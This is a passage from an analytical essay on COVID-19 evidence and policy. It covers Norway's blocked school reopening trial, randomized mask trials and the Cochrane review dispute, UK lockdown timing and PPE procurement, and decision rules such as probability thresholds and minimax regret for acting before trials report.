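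The researchers registered the trial on 4 May and paused it on 12 May, the day after all year groups had gone back, because the government had not approved it. The government refused because it thought most parents would not accept a draw to decide whether their child's school reopened, according to Fretheim (2023), in *FHI-erfaringer med vitenskapelig evaluering av tiltak under pandemien*, a talk on the institute's attempts to test its measures. A regional ethics committee also rejected the trial. It objected that children in the closed schools would miss teaching and company, that taking part would bring them little or no benefit, and that a mayor or municipal doctor could not consent on behalf of families.

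Fretheim's team appealed in June. The national ethics committee (NEM) dismissed the appeal on 15 September because schools were open and there was no longer anything to randomize. Its decision, *Prosjektåpning under pandemien* (2020), also commented on any future attempt. Children in Norway have a legal right to schooling, and the trial would have kept some of them at home after the authorities had judged it safe to return. The committee also doubted that a trial would help, because families in the two groups would mix and infect one another.

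The objection that a trial would make children miss school depends on what would have happened without the trial. In early April the government had closed every Norwegian school, so reopening some chosen by lot would have sent some children back sooner and kept nobody out longer. By the middle of May the government was ready to open all the schools, and the same trial would have kept half of them closed. Denmark, Norway and England all made some pupils wait anyway, but they chose by age, and a difference between ten-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds may have nothing to do with school. Drawing lots among schools would have been fairer to the children and more useful to researchers, provided it did not lengthen the wait.

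LeBlanc, Williamson and colleagues argue in *Individual consent in cluster randomised trials for non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2024) that the trial would not have been worth the loss of consent. LeBlanc works at the institute that proposed the trial, and the argument draws on Williamson's Evidential Pluralism. They say that a trial should override consent only if it is highly likely to close a gap in knowledge. They think this one probably would not have, because infection spreads between families with children in different schools, people who know that their school is open may take more care, and the result might not apply to another variant or season. They add that good evidence already existed that reducing contact reduces transmission.

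Their point about the trial is persuasive for May 2020. In the Oslo gym trial a few weeks later, one person in 3,016 tested positive. If infection had been equally rare among the 116,750 participants in the trial they discuss, and all of them had given a swab, the researchers would have found about 39 cases. The difference between the groups would have been statistically significant only if one had more than twice as many cases as the other, and the trial could not have detected an effect of the size SPI-M-O expected. People who seek a test are more likely to be infected than gym members in general, which would have made the effect easier to detect, but probably not by enough.

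Their claim about existing evidence is weaker. Nobody disputed that closing schools reduces contact between children, but governments needed to know how much it reduced infection, and five months after the trial collapsed Snape and Viner still described children's role in transmission as unclear. Calls for trials continued, from Fretheim, Flatø and colleagues (2020) that September in *COVID-19*, and from Cristea, Naudet and Ioannidis (2020) in October in *Preserving equipoise and performing randomised trials for COVID-19 social distancing interventions*. When English schools closed again in January 2021, researchers proposed randomizing the return to school, according to the University of Birmingham's *Randomised trials could help to clarify when we should send children back*. By then infection was common enough for a trial to detect a moderate effect, though the families in it would also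 have faced greater risk.

Fretheim's talk lists nine measures that Norwegian researchers tried and failed to test in randomized trials, including regular testing of nursing home staff and air purifiers in classrooms. Some trials would have had too few infections, and others failed because of consent rules or because politicians and local officials would not wait. Fretheim recommended that governments include trials in their plans for the next pandemic, settle the legal questions beforehand, and find out whether the public would accept random assignment.

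## What the mask trials found, and when

Norwegian researchers never got their school trial started, but other researchers ran trials of masks. The July 2026 *Supplementary Material for Greenhalgh et al ‘The mask efficacy controversy reconsidered …’* lists five randomized trials among the general public since the pandemic began. A government that refused to recommend masks without trial evidence in 2020 would have been waiting for these results. In the table, a ratio below 1 favours masks.

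| Place | When it ran | First results | Participants | What researchers assigned | Main result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | April–May 2020 | November 2020 | 4,862 | Advice to wear surgical masks | Infection: 0.82 (0.54–1.23) |
| Bangladesh | November 2020–April 2021 | September 2021 | About 342,000, in 572 villages | Free masks and promotion, by village | Infection with symptoms: 0.91 (0.82–1.00) |
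| Guinea-Bissau | July 2020–2021 | February 2024 | 39,574 | Two cloth masks each, by neighbourhood | COVID-like illness: 0.81 (0.57–1.15) |
| Norway | February–April 2023 | July 2024 | 4,647 | Wearing surgical masks in public | Respiratory symptoms: 0.71 (0.58–0.87) |
| India | First wave | 2025 | About 32,000, in 20 villages | Cotton masks and promotion, by village | Reported COVID-19: 0.96 (0.57–1.63) |

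### Protection for the wearer

The Danish trial, DANMASK-19, reported first. Researchers randomly assigned 6,024 adults to receive either advice to wear a surgical mask outside the home or no such advice, and 4,862 completed the one-month trial. The odds of infection were 18% lower in the mask group, but the confidence interval ran from 46% lower to 23% higher. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the risk, a far larger effect than most advocates of masks expected. The width of the interval implies fewer than 100 infections in the whole trial. At that infection rate, they would have needed about 17,000 people in each group, seven times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction.

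People on both sides of the debate overstated what the trial showed. Matthews called it well powered and argued in January 2021 that universal masking had been justified only while officials waited for the result, and that after that masks should be recommended in crowded places but no longer required. Matthews was right that a temporary rule needs a date for review, but the trial was inconclusive and gave officials almost no new reason to change their minds. Greenhalgh describes about half the mask group as not complying, but according to Matthews, 46% wore their masks as instructed and another 47% mostly did.

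A larger trial with DANMASK's design would still not have tested source control (reducing spread from infected wearers), which was much of the case for masks. Few Danes wore masks that spring, so participants met mostly unmasked people, and the researchers counted only the participants' own infections. *Face masks and COVID-19*, written within weeks of the result, predicted that universal masking would do more good through source control.

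The Norwegian trial had the same limitation. Researchers asked half of 4,647 adults to wear surgical masks in public places for 14 days. Respiratory symptoms were 3.2 percentage points less common in the mask group, so about 31 people had to wear masks for two weeks to prevent one of them from getting symptoms. The 2020 Norwegian estimate of 200,000 wearers was so much higher mainly because it counted only COVID-19, which was then rare in Norway.

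The Norwegian result is statistically significant, but participants reported their own symptoms and knew whether they were in the mask group. The unmasked group also went to more places with a high risk of infection. This is some evidence against the worry that masks make people careless, but it could also explain the difference in symptoms. Official records contained only 69 COVID-19 tests from the participants, too few to show whether masks had prevented COVID-19 specifically.

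### Masks for whole villages

Trials that assign whole communities can also measure source control, and the largest was in Bangladesh. In half the villages, staff gave out free masks and urged people to wear them. Mask wearing rose from 13% to 42%, based on about 800,000 direct observations. Symptomatic infections fell by 9% overall, by 11% in villages given surgical masks, and by 6% in villages given cloth masks, where the reduction was not statistically significant.

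The trial compared villages where fewer than half the people wore masks with villages where about one in eight did. If the benefit grew in proportion to mask-wearing, going from no one wearing a mask to everyone wearing one would cut infections by about 30%, but nobody has tested that.

The 9% figure is also less certain than it looks. Spira (2024), in *Reevaluating Mask Effectiveness*, points out that the researchers found 1,106 infections with symptoms in the mask villages and 1,086 in the others. The rate was lower in the mask villages only because staff had enrolled about a tenth more people there. Staff knew which villages would receive masks, and a reanalysis that Spira cites found that they may have approached households differently. If they tried harder to find people at home in the mask villages, they may have added healthy people to the count, which would lower the rate without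 preventing any infections. The researchers also tested blood only from people who reported symptoms, and those who had accepted a mask may have reported fewer.

Surgical masks cut symptomatic infections by 35% among people aged 60 and over and by 23% among those in their fifties, but the researchers found no clear effect in younger groups. A mask should filter at any age, so the difference may be due to chance, to how older and younger people wore their masks, or to older people being more likely to become ill enough to be counted.

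Nanque, Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of distributing locally produced cloth facemasks on COVID-19-like illness*, report the trial in Bissau, the capital of Guinea-Bissau. Their workshop could not make enough masks to supply every neighbourhood at once, so they drew lots to decide which received them first and supplied the others at the end. Masks were already compulsory in public. In interviews 99% of people said they wore masks, but observers in the streets saw about 40% doing so, and only half of those wore them correctly. Free masks raised observed mask wearing by three percentage points.

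The fabric stopped between 11% and 19% of particles smaller than a micron. If particles of that size carried the virus, a three-percentage-point rise in the use of such masks is unlikely to have changed infections by even 1%. The 19% reduction in COVID-like illness is therefore probably due to chance or to how people answered questions by telephone, often months later and on behalf of relatives. The researchers had expected 10% of people to fall ill, but 1.6% did. Although the trial is poor evidence about whether masks work, it does show fairly well that handing out cloth masks adds little where the law already requires masks.

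The Indian trial failed in much the same way. Use of the cotton masks peaked at 19%, while 38% of people in the comparison villages already covered their faces. About 1% of participants had a reported case of COVID-19, rather than the 15% the researchers had planned for, so the trial had almost no chance of detecting an effect.

### Respirators and the British trial plan

Only one trial tested respirators against COVID-19 in health workers. Starting in May 2020, researchers assigned staff at 29 healthcare facilities in Canada, Israel, Pakistan and Egypt to N95 respirators or medical masks. They published the results in November 2022. COVID-19 infected 47 of the 507 people assigned respirators (9.3%) and 52 of the 497 assigned medical masks (10.5%). The confidence interval ranged from a 23% lower risk with medical masks to a 69% higher risk. With only 99 infections, the trial could rule out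 a very large advantage for respirators, but not a smaller one that would still matter to hospitals.

After the disputed British decision in December 2020 to keep staff in surgical masks, the UKHSA applied for money to run its own trial, WIPPET, which would have randomized whole hospital sites. At some sites, staff would have worn FFP3 respirators for every encounter with a patient. At the others, they would have followed the existing rule and worn respirators only for aerosol-generating procedures. Randomizing whole sites would have captured infections that staff passed to one another, which a trial of individual nurses would mostly miss.

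The National Institute for Health and Care Research, the main public funder of such studies, rejected the application on 31 January 2022 but offered to review a revised one, according to Susan Hopkins's statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Two weeks earlier, the hospital guidance had changed to allow respirators after a local risk assessment, which would have made it harder to keep the two groups distinct.

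The trial seems never to have taken place. In its 2026 report on healthcare, the Inquiry found no conclusive evidence for giving all staff FFP3 respirators, which disappointed the BMA, the doctors' union, according to its article *‘Almost superhuman’ staff saved NHS from Covid disaster, inquiry finds*. The committee that set the rule had treated the lack of strong evidence as a reason to keep it, and no one later produced strong evidence.

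### The Cochrane review of 2023

Cochrane is an international network that reviews medical evidence, and many doctors regard its reviews as the most reliable available. In January 2023 it updated Tom Jefferson and colleagues' review of physical measures against respiratory viruses. The update covered 78 trials, including DANMASK and the Bangladesh trial, but many of the others took place during ordinary influenza seasons.

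Jefferson's team concluded that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference" to laboratory-confirmed influenza or COVID-19. The pooled risk ratio was 1.01, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.42. Because this interval is compatible with masks preventing more than a quarter of infections, "little or no difference" is a stronger conclusion than the numbers support. Elgersma, Fretheim and colleagues (2023) note in *Association between face mask use and risk of SARS-CoV-2 infection* that the team also said its confidence in the estimate was limited and the true effect might differ.

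Newspaper columnists took the review as proof that mask mandates had achieved nothing, and Jefferson told an interviewer there was no evidence masks made any difference. On 10 March 2023 Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, said it was inaccurate and misleading to claim the review showed that "masks don't work". She said the review had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of respiratory viruses, and that the results were inconclusive.

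Soares-Weiser's reading fits the trials better, because in most of them researchers assigned people to receive masks or advice, and many of those people did not wear a mask. But her distinction between wearing masks and promoting them does not strengthen the case for a policy of promotion, since a minister can promote or require masks but cannot ensure that people wear them.

Other critics attacked the review's methods. An essay in Scientific American accused Cochrane of putting rigour ahead of reality. *Masks Work. Distorting Science to Dispute the Evidence Doesn’t*, in the same magazine, argued that decades of engineering and occupational research had already shown that masks work. Engineering research can show that a respirator filters air, but not how many people will wear one properly all day.

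The Conversation's *Yes, masks reduce the risk of spreading COVID* made two more specific complaints. The first was that the reviewers had pooled trials in which staff wore masks all day with trials in which they wore them only near patients known to be ill, although an airborne virus can infect someone elsewhere in the building. That is a good reason to analyse the two groups separately. The second was that most of the trials had no unmasked group, so a finding of no difference might mean that both kinds of mask worked equally well. This is a fair criticism of the comparison between respirators and surgical masks, but the estimate of 1.01 came from trials that did have an unmasked group.

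Cochrane's mask reviews show how much the choice of studies matters. The sociologist Robert Dingwall writes that they had suggested little or no benefit since 2007. But *Effectiveness of face masks for reducing transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (Boulos, Curran and colleagues, 2023) reports that a pre-pandemic edition, which included observational studies, found masks and respirators the most consistent of the protective measures it examined. The 2020 update limited its evidence on masks to 14 randomized trials and no longer reached that favourable conclusion. Greenhalgh counted only one trial among the 14 that tested mask use by the public.

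### Why 66 reviews disagree

In 2024, Greenhalgh and several colleagues published a rival review of trials, laboratory research and studies of mask mandates. They later summarized it as finding that the evidence for masks was strong, consistent and definitive. "Definitive" was an overstatement. Hilda Bastian, one of the founders of Cochrane, had hoped for evidence so convincing that only the most biased people would go on arguing. After studying the new review, she wrote in *What a New Review Reveals About the Mask Effectiveness Debate*, on PLOS Blogs, that the evidence had still not reached that point.

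In February 2026, some of the same researchers asked why reviews of one body of research kept reaching different conclusions. *Synthesis challenges in complex evidence* (Greenhalgh, Ratnayake and colleagues, 2026) collected 66 systematic reviews, 59 of them published since 2020. The reviews drew on about 300 studies, of which only 26 were randomized trials. Thirty-seven reviews concluded that masks reduced infections or that respirators worked better than surgical masks. The other 29 found no effect or were inconclusive.

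Part of the disagreement came from which studies the reviews included. Sixteen reviews excluded all observational research, about nine-tenths of the evidence, and 14 of them gave no reason. Only seven included studies that compared whole regions or modelled the course of an epidemic.

Reviewers also rated the same studies differently. The researchers followed five studies through every review that used them. One was from Thailand, where early in the pandemic investigators compared 211 infected contacts of COVID-19 patients with 839 uninfected ones. Contacts who always wore a mask near the patient had 77% lower odds of infection than those who never wore one, while those who sometimes wore one did no better than those who never did. Two review teams rated this study with the same checklist. One gave it 12 points and the other gave it four. Other teams' ratings ranged from nearly perfect to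 poor.

Few reviewers asked which way a flaw would push the result. In the Thai study, 11% of the contacts counted as uninfected were never tested. Greenhalgh and colleagues calculated that even if half of them had been infected, the odds ratio would move only from 0.23 to 0.26. A more serious problem is that the contacts who always wore masks also washed their hands more, kept further from the patient and spent less time with them. Greenhalgh and colleagues cite these habits as evidence that masks don't make people careless, but they are also a reason to doubt that masks alone cut the odds by 77%.

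Almost every review that pooled observational studies included all of them, however biased. Many of the reviewers may not have had the expertise to exclude the biased ones, since only ten of the 66 teams clearly included someone who had studied masks in real outbreaks. The analysis comes from people with a stake in the dispute, and the same two authors judged the expertise of every team. Still, the scores for the Thai study are on record, and they differ too much for the checklists to be a reliable measure of quality.

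The 37 to 29 split cannot settle whether masks work, because the reviews relied on many of the same studies. Counts of individual studies can also mislead. Boulos and colleagues, writing for the Royal Society, found that 39 of 47 studies of mask-wearing reported a reduction in COVID-19, but 91% of their observational studies had at least one critical risk of bias. Crespo, Shifflett and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence of Face Masks and Masking Policies for the Prevention of SARS-CoV-2*, counted 61 of 79 studies in favour, including all three of their randomized trials. Their method records the direction of each result but ignores its size and certainty, so an inconclusive ratio of 0.82 counts in favour of masks.

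Bias can also make masks look harmful. Elgersma and colleagues used data on 3,209 Norwegians from a trial of whether glasses prevent infection, and compared people by how often they wore masks. Those who almost always wore one reported 40% more COVID-19 than those who almost never did, after adjustment for age, vaccination and other factors. Masks almost certainly did not cause the difference. Infection rates changed rapidly during the study as Norway lifted its rules, and when the researchers adjusted for this more fully, the difference shrank to 4%. Mask wearers were also more likely to get tested.

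### The newest review

The July 2026 supplement is part of the review that Williamson's team had registered in advance. The team sorted 37 studies into those that contribute evidence on whether masks work and those that do not, and rejected another 29. It rejected a Chinese survey that favoured masks, in which people without them had 12 times the risk, because only 108 people in it had gone out unmasked. It also rejected all 11 studies that had measured mask use and infection at a single point in time.

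Its treatment of the trials is less even-handed. It gave the Bangladesh trial the highest weight. It classed the trials in Denmark, India and Guinea-Bissau, which found no significant effect, as expected null results that do not count against masks. That is reasonable for the trials in India and Guinea-Bissau. But it counted an American trial in university residences as evidence for masks because students who combined them with hand hygiene had less illness late in the outbreak, although students given masks alone had slightly more illness than those given nothing. It also counted the Norwegian trial in favour, based on self-reported symptoms.

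The team's scheme has no category for a sound study that shows masks failing, so no trial could have lowered the team's estimate. The team could fix this by stating in advance how large a trial must be, and how much mask-wearing it must achieve, for a null result to count against masks.

### The sceptics' case

Halperin, Doron and colleagues (2024) give the fullest sceptical reading in *Masking for COVID-19 and other respiratory viral infections*. Several of them had vigorously promoted masks early in the pandemic. They accept that mandates may have been justified when hospitals were close to being overwhelmed. They object mainly that officials afterwards presented the benefit as established and kept the rules for years while doing almost nothing to test them. They say the CDC and the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, produced almost no such research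 and invited no proposals for it.

Their most persuasive arguments concern the observational studies. In one study, schools with mask mandates seemed to have much less transmission in class. But the schools were following a CDC rule that counted an infection as caught in school only if the pupil had been exposed to someone without a mask. Schools with mandates therefore recorded fewer infections as caught in school and more as caught elsewhere, whether or not the masks reduced transmission.

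Spira compares ten pooled analyses. Those that pooled only observational studies gave ratios between 0.12 and 0.38, while the two that used only randomized trials gave 0.91 and 1.00. Spira concludes that better studies find smaller effects, as with homeopathy. The lower figures are hard to believe, since 0.12 would mean that masks worn only part of the time prevent nearly nine in ten infections. But the pattern cannot show that the true effect is zero, because trial participants who don't wear their masks pull the estimate towards 1. Spira concedes that laboratory evidence makes masks much more plausible than homeopathy.

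Halperin and colleagues argue that if trials show no benefit, whether because masks fail or because people don't wear them, mandates fail too, though they don't claim that masks themselves are useless. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who defends a mandate on laboratory evidence alone. One study of 92 regions, cited by Crespo and colleagues, supports it, finding that mask-wearing was associated with a 25% reduction in transmission but mandates were not. The trials support it less well. None randomized a mandate, and in Bangladesh, where the campaign tripled mask-wearing, infections fell slightly. Halperin and colleagues attribute that result to possible bias, which is a fair suspicion but doesn't show that masks had no effect.

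### What waiting would have taught

An official who waited for trials would have had DANMASK by the end of 2020, five months after England began requiring face coverings in shops. The trial ruled out the possibility that advising people to wear surgical masks cuts their own risk of infection by more than about half when few others wear masks. It did not test cloth masks or whether masks protect other people.

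The Bangladesh trial had also reported by the end of 2021, with its first results coming more than 16 months after SAGE recommended cloth masks. Its ratio of 0.91 was close to the 0.93 for influenza-like illness that NERVTAG had cited in April 2020, and it fitted SAGE's guess of a small effect. The new finding for officials was that surgical masks seemed to work better than cloth, and by then factories could supply them. But many countries had already been through two winters of COVID-19 and vaccinated most of their adults.

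Results from three more trials were out by the end of 2024. Health workers in respirators did not do measurably better than those in medical masks, free cloth masks barely changed behaviour in Bissau, and Norwegians who wore masks reported fewer respiratory symptoms. The WHO had ended the international emergency in May 2023, but by the end of 2024 no trial had measured how much masks reduce the spread of COVID-19 in a rich country.

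Some of this delay was avoidable. The Bangladesh trial took about ten months from its start to its first results. If someone had begun a trial of that size in April 2020, when the WHO and NERVTAG were citing the lack of evidence, it might have produced results by February 2021. That would have been too late for the first decision on masks, but early enough to help officials decide whether to keep the rules through a second year and whether to replace cloth masks with surgical ones.

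## Decision rules for a fast crisis with poor data

Even if researchers had begun a large mask trial in April 2020, officials would have needed a mask policy for the ten months before its results came out. A decision rule is a method for making such choices when nobody knows whether a measure works. It has to account for the harm from waiting and from acting too hastily, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has examined a large example of each.

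### What a week's delay cost

The UK government ordered people to stay at home on 23 March 2020, a week after it had announced voluntary measures. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in November 2025 that the order should have come a week earlier. According to the Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, about 23,000 fewer people would then have died in England by 1 July. If the government had introduced restrictions even sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

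Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) at Imperial College London, in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, built a model that followed people of different ages from infection through care homes, hospital wards and intensive care. They fitted it to English data on deaths, hospital admissions and antibodies, then reran it with different lockdown dates. The model gave 48,600 first-wave deaths with the real date and 25,600 (range 15,900 to 38,400) with lockdown a week earlier, so locking down a week earlier could have saved about 10,000 to 33,000 lives.

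In the model, starting lockdown a week later led to 132,800 deaths. Changing the end date had a much smaller effect. Lifting the lockdown two weeks earlier would have added about 9,400 deaths by December, and lifting it two weeks later would have prevented about 8,300. A government therefore needs less evidence to start restrictions during rapid growth than to extend them afterwards.

*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used a separate model and estimated a larger benefit. If both the voluntary measures and the lockdown had started a week earlier, about 34,000 fewer people would have died by 1 June, and the full lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69. If so, acting earlier would have reduced both deaths and the burden of the restrictions.

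In a letter of February 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the Office for Statistics Regulation objected that the Inquiry's executive summary described the figure as "established" by modelling. The regulator had also learned from Neil Ferguson, one of the Imperial modellers, that the scenario moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, although the executive summary credited the whole benefit to the lockdown. The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive, but replied that the conclusion about timing rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

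Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, pointed out that the Imperial model let the trend in transmission change direction only on 12 chosen dates, including 16 and 23 March, with straight lines between them. Schools, pubs and restaurants closed on 20 March, but the model could not show a sudden drop in transmission that day, so it might attribute the drop to the lockdown. Wood and Wit rebuilt the model with a curve that could bend wherever the data required, and corrected its assumptions about how long the disease takes to develop. They found that each infected person was probably infecting fewer than one other, on average, some days before the lockdown. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, had reached a similar result by working backwards from dates of death.

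Wood and Wit concluded that the Imperial model could not soundly be used to estimate deaths under other lockdown dates. They did not conclude that lockdowns had no effect. If they are right, the milder measures introduced in the week before lockdown did much to end the epidemic's growth. That weakens the case for a legal order but not the case for starting the milder measures sooner.

Simple arithmetic is enough to support starting measures earlier. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, one of the Imperial modellers put the epidemic's doubling time in mid-March at 3.7 to 4.2 days. With a doubling time of four days, infections grow 3.4-fold in a week, so starting the same measures a week earlier would have meant about 70% fewer infections, provided people had responded in the same way. They might not have, since many were reacting to news of rising deaths.

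Other critics doubted that the timing mattered at all. The economist David Paton, writing in UnHerd (2025), cited a pooled analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by about 3% on average, and a study that found that countries that acted earlier had no fewer excess deaths. He also pointed to Sweden, which had one of the lowest excess death rates in western Europe without a lockdown. But governments often imposed lockdowns because their epidemics were already severe, which can hide the benefit. The average effect of legal orders is also weak evidence about the harm of delaying every measure while infections double twice a week. Paton's point about the harms of lockdown is stronger. He argues that the Inquiry acknowledged these harms but never weighed them against the deaths prevented.

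Heneghan and Jefferson also argued that the Inquiry had treated a hypothetical scenario as fact. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reported their claim that the modelling had not been peer-reviewed. This is wrong, because *Science Translational Medicine*, a peer-reviewed journal, had published the Imperial paper in July 2021.

The estimate also covers only the first wave. Knock and colleagues warned that an earlier lockdown might have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought forward its autumn measures. According to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, the Inquiry did not suggest that the total UK toll of 227,000 would have been lower. The Inquiry's finding is therefore much more reliable about the direction of the effect than about its size.

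A high evidentiary standard contributed to the delay. The witness who estimated the doubling time said that SAGE and its modelling group, SPI-M-O, wanted comparable estimates from several independent teams before confirming a result. The Imperial team published its first estimate of the infection fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die, on 11 February. SPI-M-O did not include such an estimate in a consensus statement until March, at least 19 days later. The witness was on the Imperial team, so this account may not be impartial. But the dates show that waiting for replication can take weeks, even when nobody is asking for a trial.

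### What haste cost

In July 2026 the Inquiry's *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026) found that the UK's four governments had spent about £14.9 billion on personal protective equipment (PPE), such as masks, gowns and gloves, and had wasted almost £10 billion.

Much of the waste came from missing data. When officials began buying in March 2020, nobody had national figures for what English hospitals held or how fast they were using it. Buyers assumed hospitals had no stock, and modellers set high targets to be safe. Officials relied on models and estimates until May. Orders also took time to arrive, so by the time supply caught up, the government had bought far more than hospitals could use before it expired.

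Haste also made fraud easier. Officials generally had 24 to 48 hours to check a supplier, and from April only four hours for a promising offer. The health department's anti-fraud unit had ten staff and no effective strategy until June, by which time supplies had stabilized. The department estimated that it lost £256 million to fraud, and it had recovered about £63 million by December 2024. The loss was less than 3% of the amount written off on equipment, although some of the £762 million of claims that the department decided not to pursue may also have involved fraud.

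To sort thousands of offers quickly, officials gave priority to suppliers referred by ministers and other senior figures. About 13% of these suppliers won contracts, compared with 1% of the others. Hallett found no corruption in the final decisions, but contracts from this "High Priority Lane" seem to have cost more per item and to have had problems more often, so referrals were a quick but poor way to screen suppliers.

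Hallett nevertheless concluded that it was "better to have too much PPE rather than too little". That is reasonable given what officials knew, because an unused gown wastes money, while a nurse without one may be infected. Much of the avoidable waste came from not collecting information that would have been easy to collect. Officials in Scotland needed only days to count ventilators by hand, and a computerized stock system set up before the pandemic would have been faster.

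Haste caused less regret in a programme to design new ventilators. The Treasury approved it while openly accepting that some designs would fail. The government wrote off £143 million on unused designs and parts, but Hallett judged that the programme's light controls suited its purpose.

### A threshold for acting before a trial

These costs suggest a rule for deciding whether to adopt a measure now or wait for a decisive trial. Let *p* be the chance that the measure works, *D* the harm it would prevent during the wait, and *C* its full cost, including money and every burden on the public, in the same units as *D*.

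Suppose first that the government cannot recover the cost, as when it buys equipment. If it acts now, it pays *C* whatever the trial later finds. If it waits and the measure turns out to be useless, it pays nothing. If it waits and the measure turns out to work, it suffers the harm *D* and then pays *C* anyway. The expected cost of waiting is therefore *p*(*C* + *D*), and the government should act now when

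*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

This condition is equivalent to *pD* > (1 − *p*)*C*. The left side is the harm the government should expect from waiting. The right side is the value of information, which here is the amount the government can expect to save by finding out first and avoiding a useless measure.

If *C* is 1 and *D* is 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, so the government should adopt the measure even if it probably won't work. For equipment, this means buying items that have only a one in ten chance of being needed. Most will go to waste, even though buying them was right. If *C* is 8 and *D* is still 10, the threshold rises to 8/18, or about 0.44.

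The condition changes if the government can test a measure while it is in force and drop it if it fails. Let *c* be the cost paid during the test. If the measure works, the government pays the later costs whether it waited or not, so these cancel out. Acting now costs an extra *c*, and waiting costs an extra *D* if the measure works. The government should act when

*p* > *c* / *D*.

Suppose the measure with a full cost of 8 costs only 2 during the test. The threshold then falls to 2/10, or 0.20, less than half its earlier value. An official who thought the measure had a 30% chance of working should reject it if the government had to commit to the whole cost at once, but adopt it if the government could stop after the test.

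The derivation depends on several assumptions:

- The trial gives a clear answer, and the government follows it. The mask trials were mostly inconclusive, and Norway's school trial never started.
- Putting the measure in force does not spoil the test. Introducing it district by district in random order satisfies this condition, but introducing it everywhere at once usually does not.
- The measure either works or fails. Most measures work to some degree, so "works" has to mean having the effect that the official used to calculate *D*.

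Officials can easily get the last assumption wrong. The influenza trials implied about a seven in eight chance that masks had some benefit. An official who used that figure for *p* but calculated *D* as if masks halved infections would greatly exaggerate the case for them.

### Why growth lowers the threshold

The harm from waiting depends heavily on how fast the epidemic is growing. If daily new infections double every four days and nothing slows them, they double seven times in 28 days, a 128-fold increase. The range of doubling times in the witness statement would give an increase of between about 100-fold and 190-fold.

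Suppose a measure would prevent 1 unit of harm during a four-week wait if infections were steady, and would have a cost of 8 units that the government could not recover. The threshold for acting is then 8/9, or 0.89, so the government should be nearly certain before acting. If infections instead double every four days, the total over the four weeks is about 26 times as large. If the measure prevents the same share of infections, it then prevents about 26 units of harm, and the threshold falls to 8/34, or 0.24. This calculation leaves out the further infections that the prevented ones would have caused.

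But epidemics seldom grow unchecked for a month, because people start to avoid one another when they hear of deaths. An official who calculates *D* from unchecked growth will therefore overestimate the benefit of a measure. Wood's reconstruction suggests that officials may have made this error with the lockdown itself, if infections were already falling when it began. The calculation should count only the harm that would occur given the precautions people would take anyway.

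By the same reasoning, the threshold should be higher once infections stop growing. In the Imperial model, a week's delay at the start added tens of thousands of deaths, while two weeks' difference at the end changed the toll by fewer than 10,000. A measure that was right to adopt at 0.20 in March may therefore be wrong to keep in June, even without new evidence on whether it works.

### Minimax regret and diversified policy

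The threshold requires an estimate of *p*, and in March 2020 officials had little basis for one. The minimax regret rule doesn't require this estimate. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result possible in the circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

If the cost cannot be recovered, a government regrets the cost *C* when it adopts a useless measure and the harm *D* when it waits on one that works. Under minimax regret, the government should therefore act whenever *D* is larger than *C*, for example when the cost is 8 and the harm is 10. This gives the same decision as assuming the measure is equally likely to work or fail, because the threshold *C*/(*C* + *D*) is below one half exactly when *D* is larger than *C*.

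Minimax regret also avoids the odd result that maximin gave for masks. Wearing masks that turn out to be useless causes little regret, while going without masks that would have worked causes a lot, so minimizing the maximum regret means wearing masks.

The economist Charles Manski showed that a government can often do better by not treating everyone alike. If it adopts the measure in only some places, it will have some regret whether or not the measure works, but if it chooses the share well, its largest possible regret is smaller than if it acted everywhere or nowhere. With a cost of 8 and a harm of 10, the best share is 10/18, or about 56%, which would be 22 districts in a country of 40. If the measure fails, the government has wasted 56% of 8, and if it works, the government has suffered 44% of 10. Both come to about 4.4, compared with a worst case of 8 for acting everywhere and 10 for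 waiting everywhere.

If officials choose each district's policy by lot, they have also begun a randomized trial. Manski proposed this approach for COVID-19 in 2020 and calls it adaptive diversification, because the government changes the share of districts under each policy as results come in. It resembles other researchers' proposals to introduce policies in random order, but it gives a reason to vary policy even when the government could act everywhere at once.

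Diversification has drawbacks in an epidemic. The calculation assumes that a measure's effect in one district does not depend on what its neighbours do, but people carry the virus between districts. People may also object to unequal treatment, even if a lottery gives everyone the same chance. Norway's government expected parents to reject a lottery for reopening schools.

Minimax regret and the probability threshold both depend on the largest harm that officials consider possible, so someone who can imagine a big enough disaster can justify almost any measure. If a measure does 8 units of harm and the imagined disaster would do 800, officials using minimax regret would act, and the probability threshold is only 0.01. Officials should therefore also consider the worst harm that the measure itself could do. Wood and Wit cite a UNICEF estimate that disruption linked to containment measures caused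 about 150,000 extra child deaths in India, and official Indian estimates that the lockdown prevented about 80,000 deaths. Both figures come from models, but they show that a measure can also cause many thousands of deaths.

### Disagreement between models

*Rational policymaking during a pandemic* (Loïc Berger and seven co-authors, PNAS, 2021) divides uncertainty into three layers. Uncertainty within a model remains even if the model is right, because chance affects the outcome. Uncertainty across models arises when nobody knows which one to trust. Uncertainty about all the models arises because every one of them simplifies and may leave out something important.

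The dispute over the 23,000 deaths involves all three layers of uncertainty. The Imperial model's range of 15,900 to 38,400 deaths covers only the uncertainty within that model. The gap between its estimate of 23,000 lives saved and the other model's 34,000 is uncertainty across models. Wood and Wit's criticism that the Imperial model ignored infection inside hospitals and seasonal changes belongs to the third layer, which no range calculated from the model can include. A minister who looked only at the range would be much too confident.

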